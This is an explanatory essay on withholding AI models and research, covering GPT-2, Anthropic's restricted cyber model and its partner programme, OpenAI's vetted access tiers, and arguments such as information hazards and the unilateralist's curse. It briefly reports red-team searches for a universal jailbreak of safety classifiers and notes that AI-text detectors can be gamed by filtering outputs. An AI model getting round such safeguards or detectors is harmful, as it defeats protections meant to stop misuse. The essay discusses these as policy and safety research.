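When OpenAI released the full model in November, it reported "minimal evidence of misuse" so far, and cited the beneficial uses it had seen and what it had learned from its partners. OpenAI had held back the full model because it wrote better than the smaller ones, so their record was a weak test of its fears. The students' copy, which anyone could have downloaded since August, was a better test. OpenAI still found little misuse, though successful automated propaganda is hard to spot.

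The critics were therefore probably right about GPT-2. Jack Clark, who worked on policy at OpenAI and later co-founded Anthropic, came to a similar view. In a passage quoted on Simon Willison's Weblog (2024), he called it "a big problem" to justify present policies with imagined future risks. The delay gave OpenAI and its partners nine months for research, but someone else published a model of the same size after about six.

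### Claude Mythos Preview and its chosen users

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make it generally available. In *Project Glasswing* (2026), the launch page of its programme for defenders, the company wrote that AI could now find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic expected this ability to spread soon and wanted defenders to have a head start. The model had already found thousands of serious flaws. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in a line of code in the video software FFmpeg that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem.

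Eleven partners joined at the launch: the cloud providers Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft, the hardware makers Apple, Nvidia, Broadcom and Cisco, the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, the bank JPMorganChase, and the nonprofit Linux Foundation. Anthropic also admitted more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They could use the model to search their own systems and open-source code for flaws, and to test their defences by attacking them. They accessed it through a service run by Anthropic or a cloud company, so they never held the weights.

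Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use of the model, then charged $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. It also donated $4 million to open-source security groups and promised to report publicly within 90 days.

Anthropic wrote in its first update on *Project Glasswing* (2026), on 22 May, that it and its partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. On 2 June it added about 150 organisations to the project from more than 15 countries, including operators of power, water, health and communications systems. It chose them for their reach, according to *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). It estimated that, for most partners, a major attack on their software could affect more than 100 million people.

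In the same announcement, Anthropic wrote that it did not have safeguards strong enough for a general release and knew of no other developer that did. A week later, on 9 June, it released Claude Fable 5 to the public and said the new safeguards were robust enough. Both statements could be true if the last tests finished that week, but outsiders could not see what had changed.

Anthropic calls Fable 5 a Mythos-class model. Separate AI systems called classifiers check each request, and an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers requests about hacking, biology, chemistry or distillation. Anthropic tells users when this happens, although at first it hid a similar downgrade for some requests about AI development, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*. Organisations that already had access to Mythos Preview could move to Claude Mythos 5,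 which is the same model as Fable 5 without the hacking safeguards.

Before the release, outsiders spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, one that works for many kinds of request, and found none. AISI made progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic admitted that the classifiers also catch harmless requests. Less than 5% of sessions trigger them, but a biologist might trigger them constantly, because Opus 4.8 answers most requests about biology and chemistry. Anthropic also began keeping all traffic on these models for 30 days to look for attacks spread over many requests.

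### OpenAI's vetted access

GPT-5.5 came close to Mythos Preview in AISI's test on a simulated network, but OpenAI put it on general sale in April with standard safeguards, which it relaxed for defenders who could prove who they were. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) sets out three levels of access.

OpenAI illustrates the differences with a published flaw in React, a widely used tool for building websites. An ordinary user who asks for a working exploit gets a refusal or an offer of safer help, such as a program that checks for vulnerable versions. A defender with Trusted Access gets the exploit and a deliberately vulnerable server to try it on, but no help running it against a live site. GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version for a smaller group of specialists, will also attack the live site. OpenAI trained it mainly to refuse less, and did not expect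 it to be much more capable than GPT-5.5.

OpenAI's approach gave far more defenders a useful model straight away, but the public had the same model, so preventing misuse depended on the safeguards. Anthropic's approach would have limited the damage if safeguards failed, but it left most defenders without the model for two months. Since June both companies have sold a model with safeguards to everyone and a less restricted one to vetted users. OpenAI, which now calls its vetting program Daybreak, considers an applicant's identity, the risk, the intended use and how much the applicant could improve the security of others.

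### What defenders repaired

The best-documented repairs are in the Firefox browser. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* reports 423 security fixes in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. Mythos Preview found 271 of these bugs, all fixed in Firefox 150, and roughly 37 more that Mozilla fixed in other releases. Together, these are about as many as Mozilla fixed in all of 2025. Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 as high severity, meaning that normal browsing, such as visiting a web page, could trigger them. An attacker would usually have to combine several such bugs to take over a computer.

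Mozilla partly credits its own software, which makes a model test each suspected bug before reporting it. Monthly fixes had already risen to between 60 and 70 in February and March, when Mozilla was using the publicly available Claude Opus 4.6. More than 100 people contributed code to the effort.

Most open-source projects have far fewer staff than Mozilla. Anthropic scanned over 1,000 of them itself and reported flaws to their maintainers, many of whom are volunteers. The May figures below come from Anthropic's update and from its public dashboard as Openwall (2026) quoted it at the time. The November figures come from the current dashboard (Anthropic, 2026) and include flaws that other Claude models found.

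| Open-source flaws, all severities | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Suspected by the models | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to have a patch | 97 | 629 |

The share of reported flaws with a patch rose from 6% to 12%, but the number without one rose from about 1,500 to about 4,500. Some of these will turn out not to be real, because Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports without an independent check. Outside security firms confirmed 94% of the suspected flaws they checked. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down.

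Firefox and the open-source projects together account for about 400 documented repairs before Fable 5 came out. The real total must be higher, because Palo Alto Networks also put over five times as many patches as usual into one release, and most partners have not published how many of their flaws they fixed.

Defenders kept their head start after the release of Fable 5, because its safeguards were meant to keep its hacking skills from the public. They had largely lost that advantage by 28 August, when Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, a model with nearly the same abilities. At about that time, Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws, checked Anthropic's figures. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports that Anthropic's dashboard counted 421 patched flaws, but the detailed list behind it had only 202. Even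 the higher figure is under 2% of the 26,153 suspected flaws that Anthropic's models had flagged by then.

Garrity also found that Claude overestimated the severity of flaws. Of the flaws that both Claude and a maintainer had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. In 18 cases, someone had fixed the flaw before Anthropic reported it.

Anthropic keeps most details of the flaws secret until users have had time to install a fix. Until then, it publishes a hash of each report, a short code computed from the text that nobody can turn back into the text. Once Anthropic reveals the report, anyone can recompute the hash to confirm that the same text existed when the hash was published, though this doesn't prove that the flaw is real. The security expert Bruce Schneier noted in June that almost none of the flaws had a patch and called the lack of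 detail "a big problem" (Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, 2026).

Many repairs did not require a restricted model. Claude Security, a product for companies, ran on the publicly available Opus 4.7 and helped customers patch over 2,100 flaws in the three weeks before 22 May. This was more than 20 times the number of open-source patches in the table for the same date. The companies were fixing their own code, while a volunteer maintainer has to verify a stranger's report before starting a repair. In August Anthropic announced a $35 million fund to give open-source developers free use of Claude for this work, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026).

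### Whether Mythos was overrated

Sceptics had a good example in curl, a data-transfer tool whose code is among the most thoroughly checked in the world. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, reported in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026) that the model had claimed to find five vulnerabilities, but only one was real, and it was of low severity. He saw no evidence that Mythos was better at finding problems than earlier tools.

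Mythos missed 18 flaws in curl that a community effort later found, according to SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl*. All 18 were of medium or low severity, and one was 25 years old.

Mozilla was far more enthusiastic, but it too had seen only bugs that an elite human researcher could have found (The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*). O'Connor and Roccia, in *Mythos*, told security teams that they "could already do this" and should focus more on the workflow than the model. *Against credulous AI hype* advises treating everything a developer publishes about a new model as advertising. It criticizes, among others, the podcast host Rob Wiblin, who had made an alarmed video about Mythos. Wiblin later put himself at "50/50" on whether the model's abilities had been overstated (Wiblin, in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*).

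Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) distinguishes finding a flaw from writing an exploit for it. On about fifteen benchmarks, which mostly test exploit writing, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some early comparisons rated the two models as equal because they used an older version of Mythos than the one Anthropic gave its partners.

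The evidence on finding flaws is weaker. In April, the number of serious flaws on public record at 21 organisations was 142% above the 2025 average, and in May it was 262% above. But the organisations were spending much more on looking for flaws, partly with Anthropic's free credits, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws for the same money. Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview's advantage here was mostly that it raised fewer false alarms and was better at judging which flaws mattered.

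If Epoch AI is right, Anthropic had good reason to withhold Mythos Preview, since the model's clearest advance was in the skill that attackers need most. Defenders may not have needed this particular model, because they could have found many of the flaws with models already on sale. After April, what they mainly lacked was people to check reports and write patches. The announcement itself may have helped them, since Anthropic says it prompted many other organisations to search their own code with public models.

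OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public with safeguards, and no catastrophe followed. This suggests that Anthropic might safely have released Mythos Preview with safeguards sooner, though that model was considerably better than GPT-5.5 at writing exploits.

### Who chooses the users

Anthropic chose the partners and consulted the US government about the expansion. All eleven launch partners have their headquarters in the United States. The June expansion included organizations elsewhere, and the Financial Times reported that NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, received access (SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations*, 2026).

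The best argument for starting with large suppliers is that their repairs protect everyone who uses their software. A Firefox user in a country with no partners still gets the 271 fixes. But those fixes don't protect a hospital's or small utility's own software. In June, Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. It had admitted about 200 organisations by then.

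In October Anthropic replaced invitations with applications, under rules set out in its *Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

| Tier | Permitted work | Who may apply | Approved users |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Defense Access | Analysing malware, responding to attacks, checking whether a flaw is real | Organisations and individuals with a paid plan | No default limit |
| Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Organisations only | Up to 75 |
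| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on systems such as power grids, flight systems and interbank transfers | Organisations only | Up to 25 |

An individual applicant must show government ID and may have to take a live selfie. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access within two days. Red Team Access takes two weeks or more and requires background checks and evidence of professional standing, such as an accreditation. A small testing firm without an accreditation can qualify if it has been registered for at least a year, employs two certified testers and can document recent work for a client.

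These rules are reasonable precautions against impostors, but they favour established firms. However good their record, an independent researcher who lives on bug bounties can get only the lowest tier, which doesn't cover writing exploits. Such outsiders still matter, since people outside Mozilla reported 41 of the bugs it fixed in April. Criminals can avoid these rules by using GLM-5.3, which they can download without applying for access.

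Anthropic and the US government jointly review every application for Specialized Access. A European or Asian grid operator that wants to test its defences at this level therefore depends on the goodwill of a foreign company and a foreign government.

*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* proposed an alternative in 2021, a neutral "staged release board" that would decide who gets early access. Testers who depend on the developer for access may hesitate to publish unflattering results for fear of losing it, and a board could remove that worry. In April, Anthropic similarly wrote that an independent body might be the ideal home for large security projects of this kind. In its October rules, Anthropic kept the right to narrow or withdraw anyone's access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

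## Reasons for and against withholding research results

A developer that restricts access to a model may still publish enough for others to build one like it. The two students who rebuilt GPT-2 in 2019 worked from OpenAI's outline of its training data and another team's published code. Some researchers therefore want to withhold results as well as models, although AI has a strong tradition of open publication. In *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, Whittlestone and Ovadya trace the disagreement to differing beliefs about how much harm misuse and secrecy would each cause, whether withholding results prevents misuse, and whether much more dangerous systems are coming soon. Someone can take misuse very seriously and still oppose withholding results because they think it won't work.

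### What a laboratory can be open about

*Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (Bostrom, 2017) was an early academic analysis of the question. Its author, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, then directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. He considered how openness would affect two long-term problems: how to make very advanced AI do what its designers intend (the control problem), and how to get the people who hold such AI to use it for the common good (the political problem). He concluded that the effect depends on what a laboratory is open about.

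| Subject of openness | Expected benefit | Main worry | Bostrom's view |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Source code and science | Existing techniques spread at almost no cost | A closer race to build advanced AI | Good in the near term, probably harmful late in the race |
| Data | Much the same as for science | Also the privacy of people in the data | Similar to science, though many data sets suit only one application |
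| Safety techniques and risk analysis | Every developer can use them, and outsiders can improve them | They may reveal other technical details | Good |
| Capabilities and forecasts | Governments and the public can prepare | Developers may race harder if they know how close their rivals are | Mixed |
| Goals, plans and governance | Outsiders can supervise the project, and rivals have more reason to trust it | Little | Good |

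Bostrom favoured almost any increase in openness in the near term. He was less sure about a rule that forced every company to publish. Companies that cannot profit from their ideas may spend less on research, but the rule would also keep them from duplicating each other's work, and he could not tell which effect would be larger.

Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, considered papers and data safer to share than code, because it is hard to reproduce a result from a paper alone. She also suggested that developers publish the code that defines a system's objective, so that the public could check what the system was for, and withhold the code that optimises it. Publishing the objective would reveal little about a current language model, whose behaviour depends much more on its training examples than on its pre-training objective.

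### How openness could tighten a race

If every developer has the same algorithms, they differ only in computing power and data, and more of them end up close to the front. Bostrom expected this to harm safety. Suppose a laboratory has a very capable system working but needs another six months to build and test the means of controlling it. With a one-year lead it can take the six months, but with a two-month lead, taking them would let a less careful competitor overtake it. Similarly, a laboratory whose safe version runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one can stick to the safe version only while nobody else is close. Having more competitors near the front also makes it more likely that at least one will go ahead without adequate safeguards.

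By 2026 the race was about that close. Competitors matched Claude Mythos Preview's hacking skills within weeks or months, even though Anthropic had not shared its methods. One laboratory's secrecy is therefore not enough to create the slack that Bostrom wanted, though more openness could shrink the lead further.

Bostrom also saw long-term benefits in openness, which makes a small group less likely to keep the gains from advanced AI for itself. Developers who expect to share in those gains even if they lose the race have less reason to cut corners. He still judged a tighter race to be harmful if the main goal is to reduce the risk of a permanent catastrophe for humanity. People who prioritize those alive today may judge differently, because almost 1% of the population dies each year and advanced AI might bring life-saving technology sooner.

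Results published long before the critical stage would probably have spread by then anyway, so a laboratory could publish freely at first and stop later. But a laboratory that keeps the option to stop has not committed itself to sharing, and Bostrom acknowledged that this removes one of the main reasons for openness.

### Information hazards

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) introduced the term "information hazard" for the risk that spreading true information will cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The term does not cover false information, which can also do harm.

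Bostrom calls information a data hazard when its details are what make it dangerous, as with the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. In AI, a working exploit or the weights of a dangerous model would qualify. An idea hazard is a general idea that is dangerous even without the details, because a well-prepared reader can work them out. Sometimes such a reader only needs to learn that something is possible, as OpenAI's competitors did from o1.

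Drawing attention to facts that are already public can create a risk, called an attention hazard. Someone who wants to do harm has many options and does not know which would work best, so a careful report on society's worst weaknesses can narrow the search. "It is already on the internet" is therefore a weaker defence of publication than it sounds. Clumsy secrecy can also draw attention to an idea, since people infer that a guarded idea must be valuable. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir by Peter Wright that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

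Bostrom aimed only to catalogue information hazards. He did not estimate how common or serious they are, or weigh them against the benefits of knowledge. Calling a result an information hazard means that publishing it could cause harm, but does not settle whether to publish it.

He also described a case in which it is better not to do the research at all. If a country can only ever keep its latest generation of weapons secret from its enemy, inventing new generations faster leaves its lead unchanged and gives both sides more destructive weapons sooner. The argument would apply to AI if open-weight models stay roughly the same distance behind the leading models. It supports slower development, a much larger demand than withholding papers.

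### When publication helps attackers more than defenders

The same paper can help a criminal carry out an attack and help someone else prevent it. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) examines which effect is likely to be stronger. Shevlane and Dafoe noticed that both sides of the argument over GPT-2 borrowed ideas from computer security, where researchers commonly tell a software maker about a flaw, give it time to prepare a fix, and then publish. OpenAI called its staged release an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from that field. Its critics replied that attackers would build their own models regardless and that defenders needed to study the threat.

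Shevlane and Dafoe doubted that what holds for software flaws also holds for AI. The table applies their main questions to a software flaw and to AI that imitates voices, which criminals had recently used to impersonate a chief executive over the phone.

| Question | Flaw in a program | AI that imitates voices |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Would attackers get the knowledge anyway? | Often, because flaws are plentiful and easier to find than new science | Many could rebuild a system from a paper, but few could have had the original idea |
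| Can attackers use it? | Easily, if someone supplies working attack code | More easily if the researchers also publish code or a trained model |
| Do defenders learn something new? | Yes, if the flaw was one of many hidden ones | Less, if the misuse is obvious or the defenders have strong AI teams of their own |
| Is there a good defence? | Usually a patch, often ready within weeks, that removes the flaw completely | No cheap one, because people rely on voices to recognise each other |
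| Can the defence reach everyone? | Yes, through automatic updates | Only if a great many people change their habits or someone monitors their calls |

AI often imitates people, so it may exploit ordinary and useful social habits that nobody can patch, such as trusting a familiar voice. Software that detects AI-made material offers limited protection, because an attacker can use the detector to select output that passes or to train a model to produce it. The developers of Grover, a model that writes fake news articles, found that the articles left after filtering with their detector were harder to catch. Retraining the detector then required many of these new articles.

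Publication makes the most difference to people who are skilled enough to apply a result but not to discover it themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of skill the "Goldilocks zone", and it depends on what the researchers release. A new scientific insight mainly helps strong teams that had not quite reached it. Code helps weaker teams, since strong ones could write their own from the paper, and weights help people who cannot afford to train a model. Publishing the idea but withholding the code therefore hinders amateurs more than rival laboratories or states. That protection may not last, because others often turn a paper into easy-to-use tools.

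Researchers often defend publication by saying that someone else will soon publish the same result. Shevlane and Dafoe exclude this argument because they want each researcher to ask what the whole field should do. Otherwise, every researcher could use the others as an excuse to publish. Their approach is right for a conference or funder that sets rules for many people. It is less convincing for a researcher who knows that others will publish anyway, because withholding one paper then protects nobody.

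They tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would reduce security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. They did not measure this, and GPT-2, their leading example, caused much less visible harm than OpenAI had feared. They also left out benefits unrelated to security, such as medical and economic progress, which could make a result worth publishing even if it failed their test.

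By 2026 hacking had become one of the main worries about AI, but the lessons of computer security still do not fully apply. Quick and complete repair made disclosure safe in the past, and such repair is not assured for flaws found by automated hacking. Publishing a method that makes any model better at finding flaws is different from publishing a single flaw, because the method can turn up thousands, each of which needs its own patch. Open-source maintainers already receive reports faster than they can patch the flaws. The patches can also help attackers, as Epoch AI's Firefox test showed.

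### The unilateralist's curse

Suppose five laboratories independently discover a method that would do more harm than good if anyone published it. All five want only what is best for the world, but each has a 20% chance of misjudging the method and publishing it. The chance that all five keep quiet is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so the method gets out with a probability of 67%. In general, with N laboratories and a chance p that each one misjudges,

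P = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

With ten laboratories, P rises to 89%.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named the problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. In their model, each party estimates the value of an action with a random error and acts if the estimate is above zero. If the true value is −1 and the errors have a standard deviation of 1, a single party acts about 16% of the time, while the chance that at least one of four parties acts is about 50%. The chance rises even though nobody in the model is selfish or biased towards action, because the most optimistic party decides for everyone, much as the winner of an auction is often the bidder who most overestimated the prize.

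The 67% figure is correct only if the five laboratories make their mistakes independently. But they hire from the same universities and read the same papers, so they may all make the same mistake. The next table shows how shared judgement affects three ways of deciding. In the "half shared" column, all five reach the same judgement half the time and judge independently the other half. The last column covers a useful result that each laboratory has a 20% chance of mistaking for a harmful one.

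| Who decides | Harmful result gets out: independent judgement | Harmful result gets out: half shared | Harmful result gets out: fully shared | Useful result stays secret: independent judgement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Each laboratory alone | 67% | 44% | 20% | 0.03% |
| A majority of the five | 6% | 13% | 20% | 6% |
| All five must agree to publish | 0.03% | 10% | 20% | 67% |

Shared judgement weakens the unilateralist's curse, because five laboratories that always reach the same judgement are no more likely to err than one. It also makes voting less useful, because five votes based on the same influential essay reflect only one opinion. A commenter on *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* gives the example of a population in which 90% take their views from the same guru, which makes the guru's opinion look like a broad consensus.

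Laboratories that understand the unilateralist's curse can partly protect themselves without a vote. Suppose five laboratories have the same result, which is equally likely to be harmful or useful, and each independently has a 20% chance of misjudging which it is. If one favours publication and learns that the other four have decided against it, that laboratory is 64 times as likely to be wrong as the other four are. Their silence is evidence only if they have the result and kept quiet because they thought it harmful, and not, for example, because they had not had time to write it up.

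*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* considers what happens if everyone reasons this way. If researchers always deferred to each other's silence, nobody would ever publish, and silence would no longer be evidence of anything. The solution is for each researcher who favours publication to go ahead only some of the time. That should be about 15% of cases if there are 15 researchers who are each right 75% of the time and who consider publishing a harmful paper as bad as withholding a useful one. In that model, a harmful paper gets out 43% of the time, compared with 99% if everyone simply acts on their own judgement, but a useful paper stays unpublished 18% of the time. A majority vote lowers both error rates to about 2%.

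Real laboratories would find such a vote hard to organise. They may not know who else has the result, and they cannot ask without hinting at it. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) point out in *The Unilateralist's Curse*, an earlier version of the paper, that outsiders cannot judge whether a secret is dangerous until they have been told it. Letting only those who already have the result vote would exclude the people whom a mistake would harm. It would also exclude researchers who never began the work because they thought it too dangerous, which may make a vote for publication more likely.

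Bostrom and colleagues recommend a "principle of conformity" for such situations. Under this principle, people should think for themselves but defer to the group before acting, by following a vote, existing laws and customs, or a guess at how the others would vote.

### When one party imposes secrecy

Supporters of openness can use the same arithmetic, because when publication needs everyone's consent, the most pessimistic person decides. If a laboratory lets any of three reviewers block a paper, and each has an independent 20% chance of mistaking a useful paper for a harmful one, it will suppress about 49% of its useful papers. Former Google DeepMind researchers have described a similar rule, under which staff must convince several colleagues before they can publish. Bostrom and colleagues accept the point and treat it as the reverse of the unilateralist's curse.

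The argument applies best when only one laboratory has a useful result. By withholding it, that laboratory decides for everyone, just as the laboratory that publishes does in the original example. If several laboratories have the result, no single one can keep it secret. Wrongly withholding a result is also easier to correct than wrongly publishing it, since the laboratory can publish later, though anyone the result would have protected goes without it until then.

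The custom of openness in AI research isn't quite enough for the principle of conformity to require publication. Bostrom and colleagues would defer to a custom only if the bias would disappear once everyone followed it, and a custom of publishing everything would release every harmful result.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that history favours people who acted against the consensus. Its examples include Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, and the physician Ignaz Semmelweis. It adds that people already face plenty of pressure to conform, from social disapproval to lawsuits, and that those who want someone to hold back should point to a specific harm. Bostrom and colleagues had already conceded that the historical record is unclear. They suggested that people may remember successful mavericks better than failed ones, and that scientists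 may now feel less pressure to conform than in earlier centuries.

It is reasonable to ask for specific harms, because the unilateralist's curse does not by itself show that any particular result is dangerous. If a result is useful, it is an advantage to have five people who can each decide independently whether to publish it. The curse is a reason for extra caution only if there are already grounds to think that publication might do serious and lasting damage.

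The model also assumes that everyone is trying to serve the common good, but AI companies have commercial reasons both to publish and to withhold. A company that gains from secrecy can describe it as restraint. The 2013 paper warns that better coordination may help already powerful groups, and compares them to mafia bosses whose cartel survives because each defers to the others. An agreement among a few leading AI companies to keep results from everyone else could prevent misuse, but it could also protect their market, and outsiders would have trouble telling which purpose it served.

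### Safety research that also improves capabilities

Bostrom considered openness about safety techniques clearly good as long as it did not spill over into other kinds of openness. Safety researchers disagree about how often it does. Much of the dispute concerns interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Someone who understands why a model fails at a task may see how to make it succeed, and companies can use that insight to build more powerful systems.

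Some supporters of interpretability expect that part of the field will have to become private because it may produce insights that help people build stronger models. They do not want to close it yet, because they think it is still far from such insights and gains from having many contributors. In the long run, they would like a network of researchers from different organisations who share results freely and promise not to use them to build stronger models. They consider it far more urgent to stop publishing work openly meant to increase capabilities.

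Others in the field would keep nearly all ideas about AI private among trusted safety researchers. They reason that many more people, with much more money, are trying to make AI powerful than to make it safe, so a public idea will usually help the larger group more. They think even a small contribution can help that group, as can drawing attention to something already published. They want safety to be solved before AI becomes dangerously capable, and would accept slower safety research if secrecy slowed the companies even more.

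Critics of withholding results reply that an untested idea is worth little to a company, because researchers produce far more ideas than anyone has time to try and companies don't know which ones work. A safety researcher outside the leading laboratories probably overestimates how new an insight is, and won't find out if they are too worried to discuss it. Secrecy also makes it harder for people to think well about the problem together. Somebody also has to decide whom to trust with the results, and may be tempted to choose their own friends.

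Critics of keeping everything secret have the stronger argument. But their argument implies that a thorough experiment is more hazardous to publish than a speculative essay, because the experiment shows which idea works. The best safety research may therefore be the riskiest to publish, even though it is what other safety researchers most need to read.

It can be hard to tell before publication whether a result will do more good than harm. For example, researchers developed reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, partly to make AI follow human wishes. The method also made chatbots useful enough to sell, and the income paid for more powerful models. Safety researchers still disagree about whether it did more good than harm, years after they could see the consequences, so nobody could have judged this reliably before publication.

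*On closed-door AI safety research* describes the opposite danger, that a company will keep a safety method to itself and leave everyone else's models less safe. It calls this "safety hoarding" and suggests several motives. A company may want to be known as the only safe one, or to be ready before its rivals when regulation tightens. It may also prefer not to reveal a method it considers too expensive to use, since people would ask why the company hadn't used it. Other companies then repeat the work or release models without the method, and outside researchers have to guess which problems someone has already solved.

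The evidence that AI laboratories hoard safety research is weak. Current and former employees confirm that laboratories leave some safety work unpublished, but *On closed-door AI safety research* acknowledges that ordinary reasons such as lack of time probably explain most of it. The clearest example comes from the self-driving car industry, where workers in a 2025 study by Sandhaus and colleagues described crash data as private knowledge that gave their companies an edge. Hoarding may have some benefits, because companies that cannot use a rival's safety work have to employ their own safety researchers.

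Some safety results should stay private, at least for a while. For example, if researchers find a way to defeat the safeguards of a model that millions of people use, they can report it to the developer before publishing it. Sharing results only among the large companies would solve part of the problem, but it would leave out universities, smaller developers, and many developers of open-weight models. Open-weight developers cannot monitor or ban users, so they depend most on safety methods that work inside the model.

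### Error-checking, concentrated power and rediscovery

Withholding a result also keeps outsiders from finding its mistakes. Outsiders could question Anthropic's count of patched software flaws, for example, only because the company had also published the list behind it. Bostrom thought that safety claims need this checking more than claims about ability. A developer that overrates its model's ability soon sees the model fail, but may get no warning if it overrates the model's safety. He compared this to the debate over experiments that make flu viruses more transmissible, in which epidemiologists offered a perspective from outside the group doing the experiments.

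Private review could catch some of these errors. A laboratory can show a dangerous result to a few outsiders who promise to keep it secret, but the laboratory chooses these reviewers, and they are less free to say what they found.

Secrecy also favours large organisations, because a small one cannot make every discovery itself. Bostrom illustrates this with a model that he calls too simple to be realistic. Each key idea occurs to a single researcher at a rate r per year, so that the chance of having had it after y years is 1 − e^(−ry). For a group of n researchers who work together, the chance is 1 − e^(−rny). If building the system takes k secret ideas, the group's advantage over the individual is

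[(1 − e^(−rny)) / (1 − e^(−ry))]ᵏ

If ry is 0.1, one person has about a 10% chance of having each idea. A group of ten is then 6.6 times as likely to succeed as one person when all but one of the ideas are public, and 293 times as likely when three are secret. When everyone keeps secrets, small teams can't compete, and a few large laboratories decide what AI will do.

Openness would not spread power evenly, because when all developers know the same methods, the one with the most chips has the advantage. Bostrom noted that openness could therefore strengthen governments and companies that are already rich, at least when computing power is the main constraint. A university without thousands of chips would benefit from published methods mainly by using them to study and criticise what the laboratories do.

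Other researchers may also rediscover a withheld result, as DeepSeek did when it worked out an approach like the one behind o1. Shevlane and Dafoe accept that the most capable states may not need published papers, but they warn against considering only the strongest attackers. A criminal group without researchers will not rediscover a new training method, but it benefits as soon as someone else explains it.

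Rediscovery also increases the number of people who could publish. Suppose one laboratory withholds a result and ten others each have a 20% chance of finding it within a year. On average two of them will find it, and the chance that at least one does is 89%. Each laboratory that finds it decides separately whether to publish, so the secret becomes less safe every year, even if nobody leaks it.

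## Withholding rules adopted by researchers and laboratories

AI researchers routinely post their papers on a free public website before journals review them. Since 2018, a few institutes and companies have set rules to withhold some results. Some wanted to slow the development of dangerous AI, others wanted to protect their products, and several gave both reasons.

### Secrecy by default

In November 2018 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley that studies the risks of very advanced AI, stopped publishing its research by default. Its executive director, Nate Soares, explained in *2018 Update* that most results would stay inside the institute unless someone there explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific benefit for safety. The rule had no time limit. According to Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes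 radio silent*, MIRI was the first organisation to stop openly publishing all its findings.

MIRI was trying to make basic ideas, such as what it means to aim a powerful system at a goal, clear enough for engineers to rely on. Soares could not tell whether success would also help people build more powerful AI. The resulting safety theory might resemble interval arithmetic, which calculates with an upper and a lower bound instead of a single rounded number. Interval arithmetic shows how large an error could be but doesn't make calculations faster, so a theory like it would be best published widely. Or the theory might resemble probability theory, which can't recognise a cat in a photograph by itself, but which researchers relied on when they discovered the methods that can. A theory like that might speed up AI in ways nobody could foresee, so Soares wanted to be able to delay publication for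 a very long time.

He also believed secrecy would help the researchers think. Staff who expected to publish shied away from ideas whose consequences they had not yet checked. They reported thinking more freely at retreats and in rooms where everyone had agreed to keep the discussion private. Under the new rule, they could tell colleagues about an idea first and consider its dangers later, before anyone told the public.

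Soares thought outsiders would lose little by waiting. He compared MIRI's work to the notebooks of Michael Faraday, whose discoveries about electromagnetism became much easier to use once James Clerk Maxwell expressed them in a few equations. But this comparison weakens the argument about danger, because notes too confused to help other safety researchers would probably not help a company build a product either, at least until someone made them clearer.

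He expected the drawbacks to be substantial. MIRI would find it harder to attract and judge recruits, would get less criticism from outside, and would have less to show donors. Other people might also waste time rediscovering the same results. MIRI accepted these drawbacks partly because money had become less scarce.

At the end of 2020 MIRI announced that the research it had kept private had largely failed and that it would look for other approaches. It later put most of its effort into warning the public and governments, which in 2018 it had chosen to leave to others. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, had told Axios that MIRI's decision to keep research private was useful, if only because the field would learn what such secrecy leads to. The field has learned little so far, because most of the technical work is still private and outsiders can't judge whether it was ever dangerous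 or whether open criticism would have exposed its problems sooner.

### A need-to-know rule

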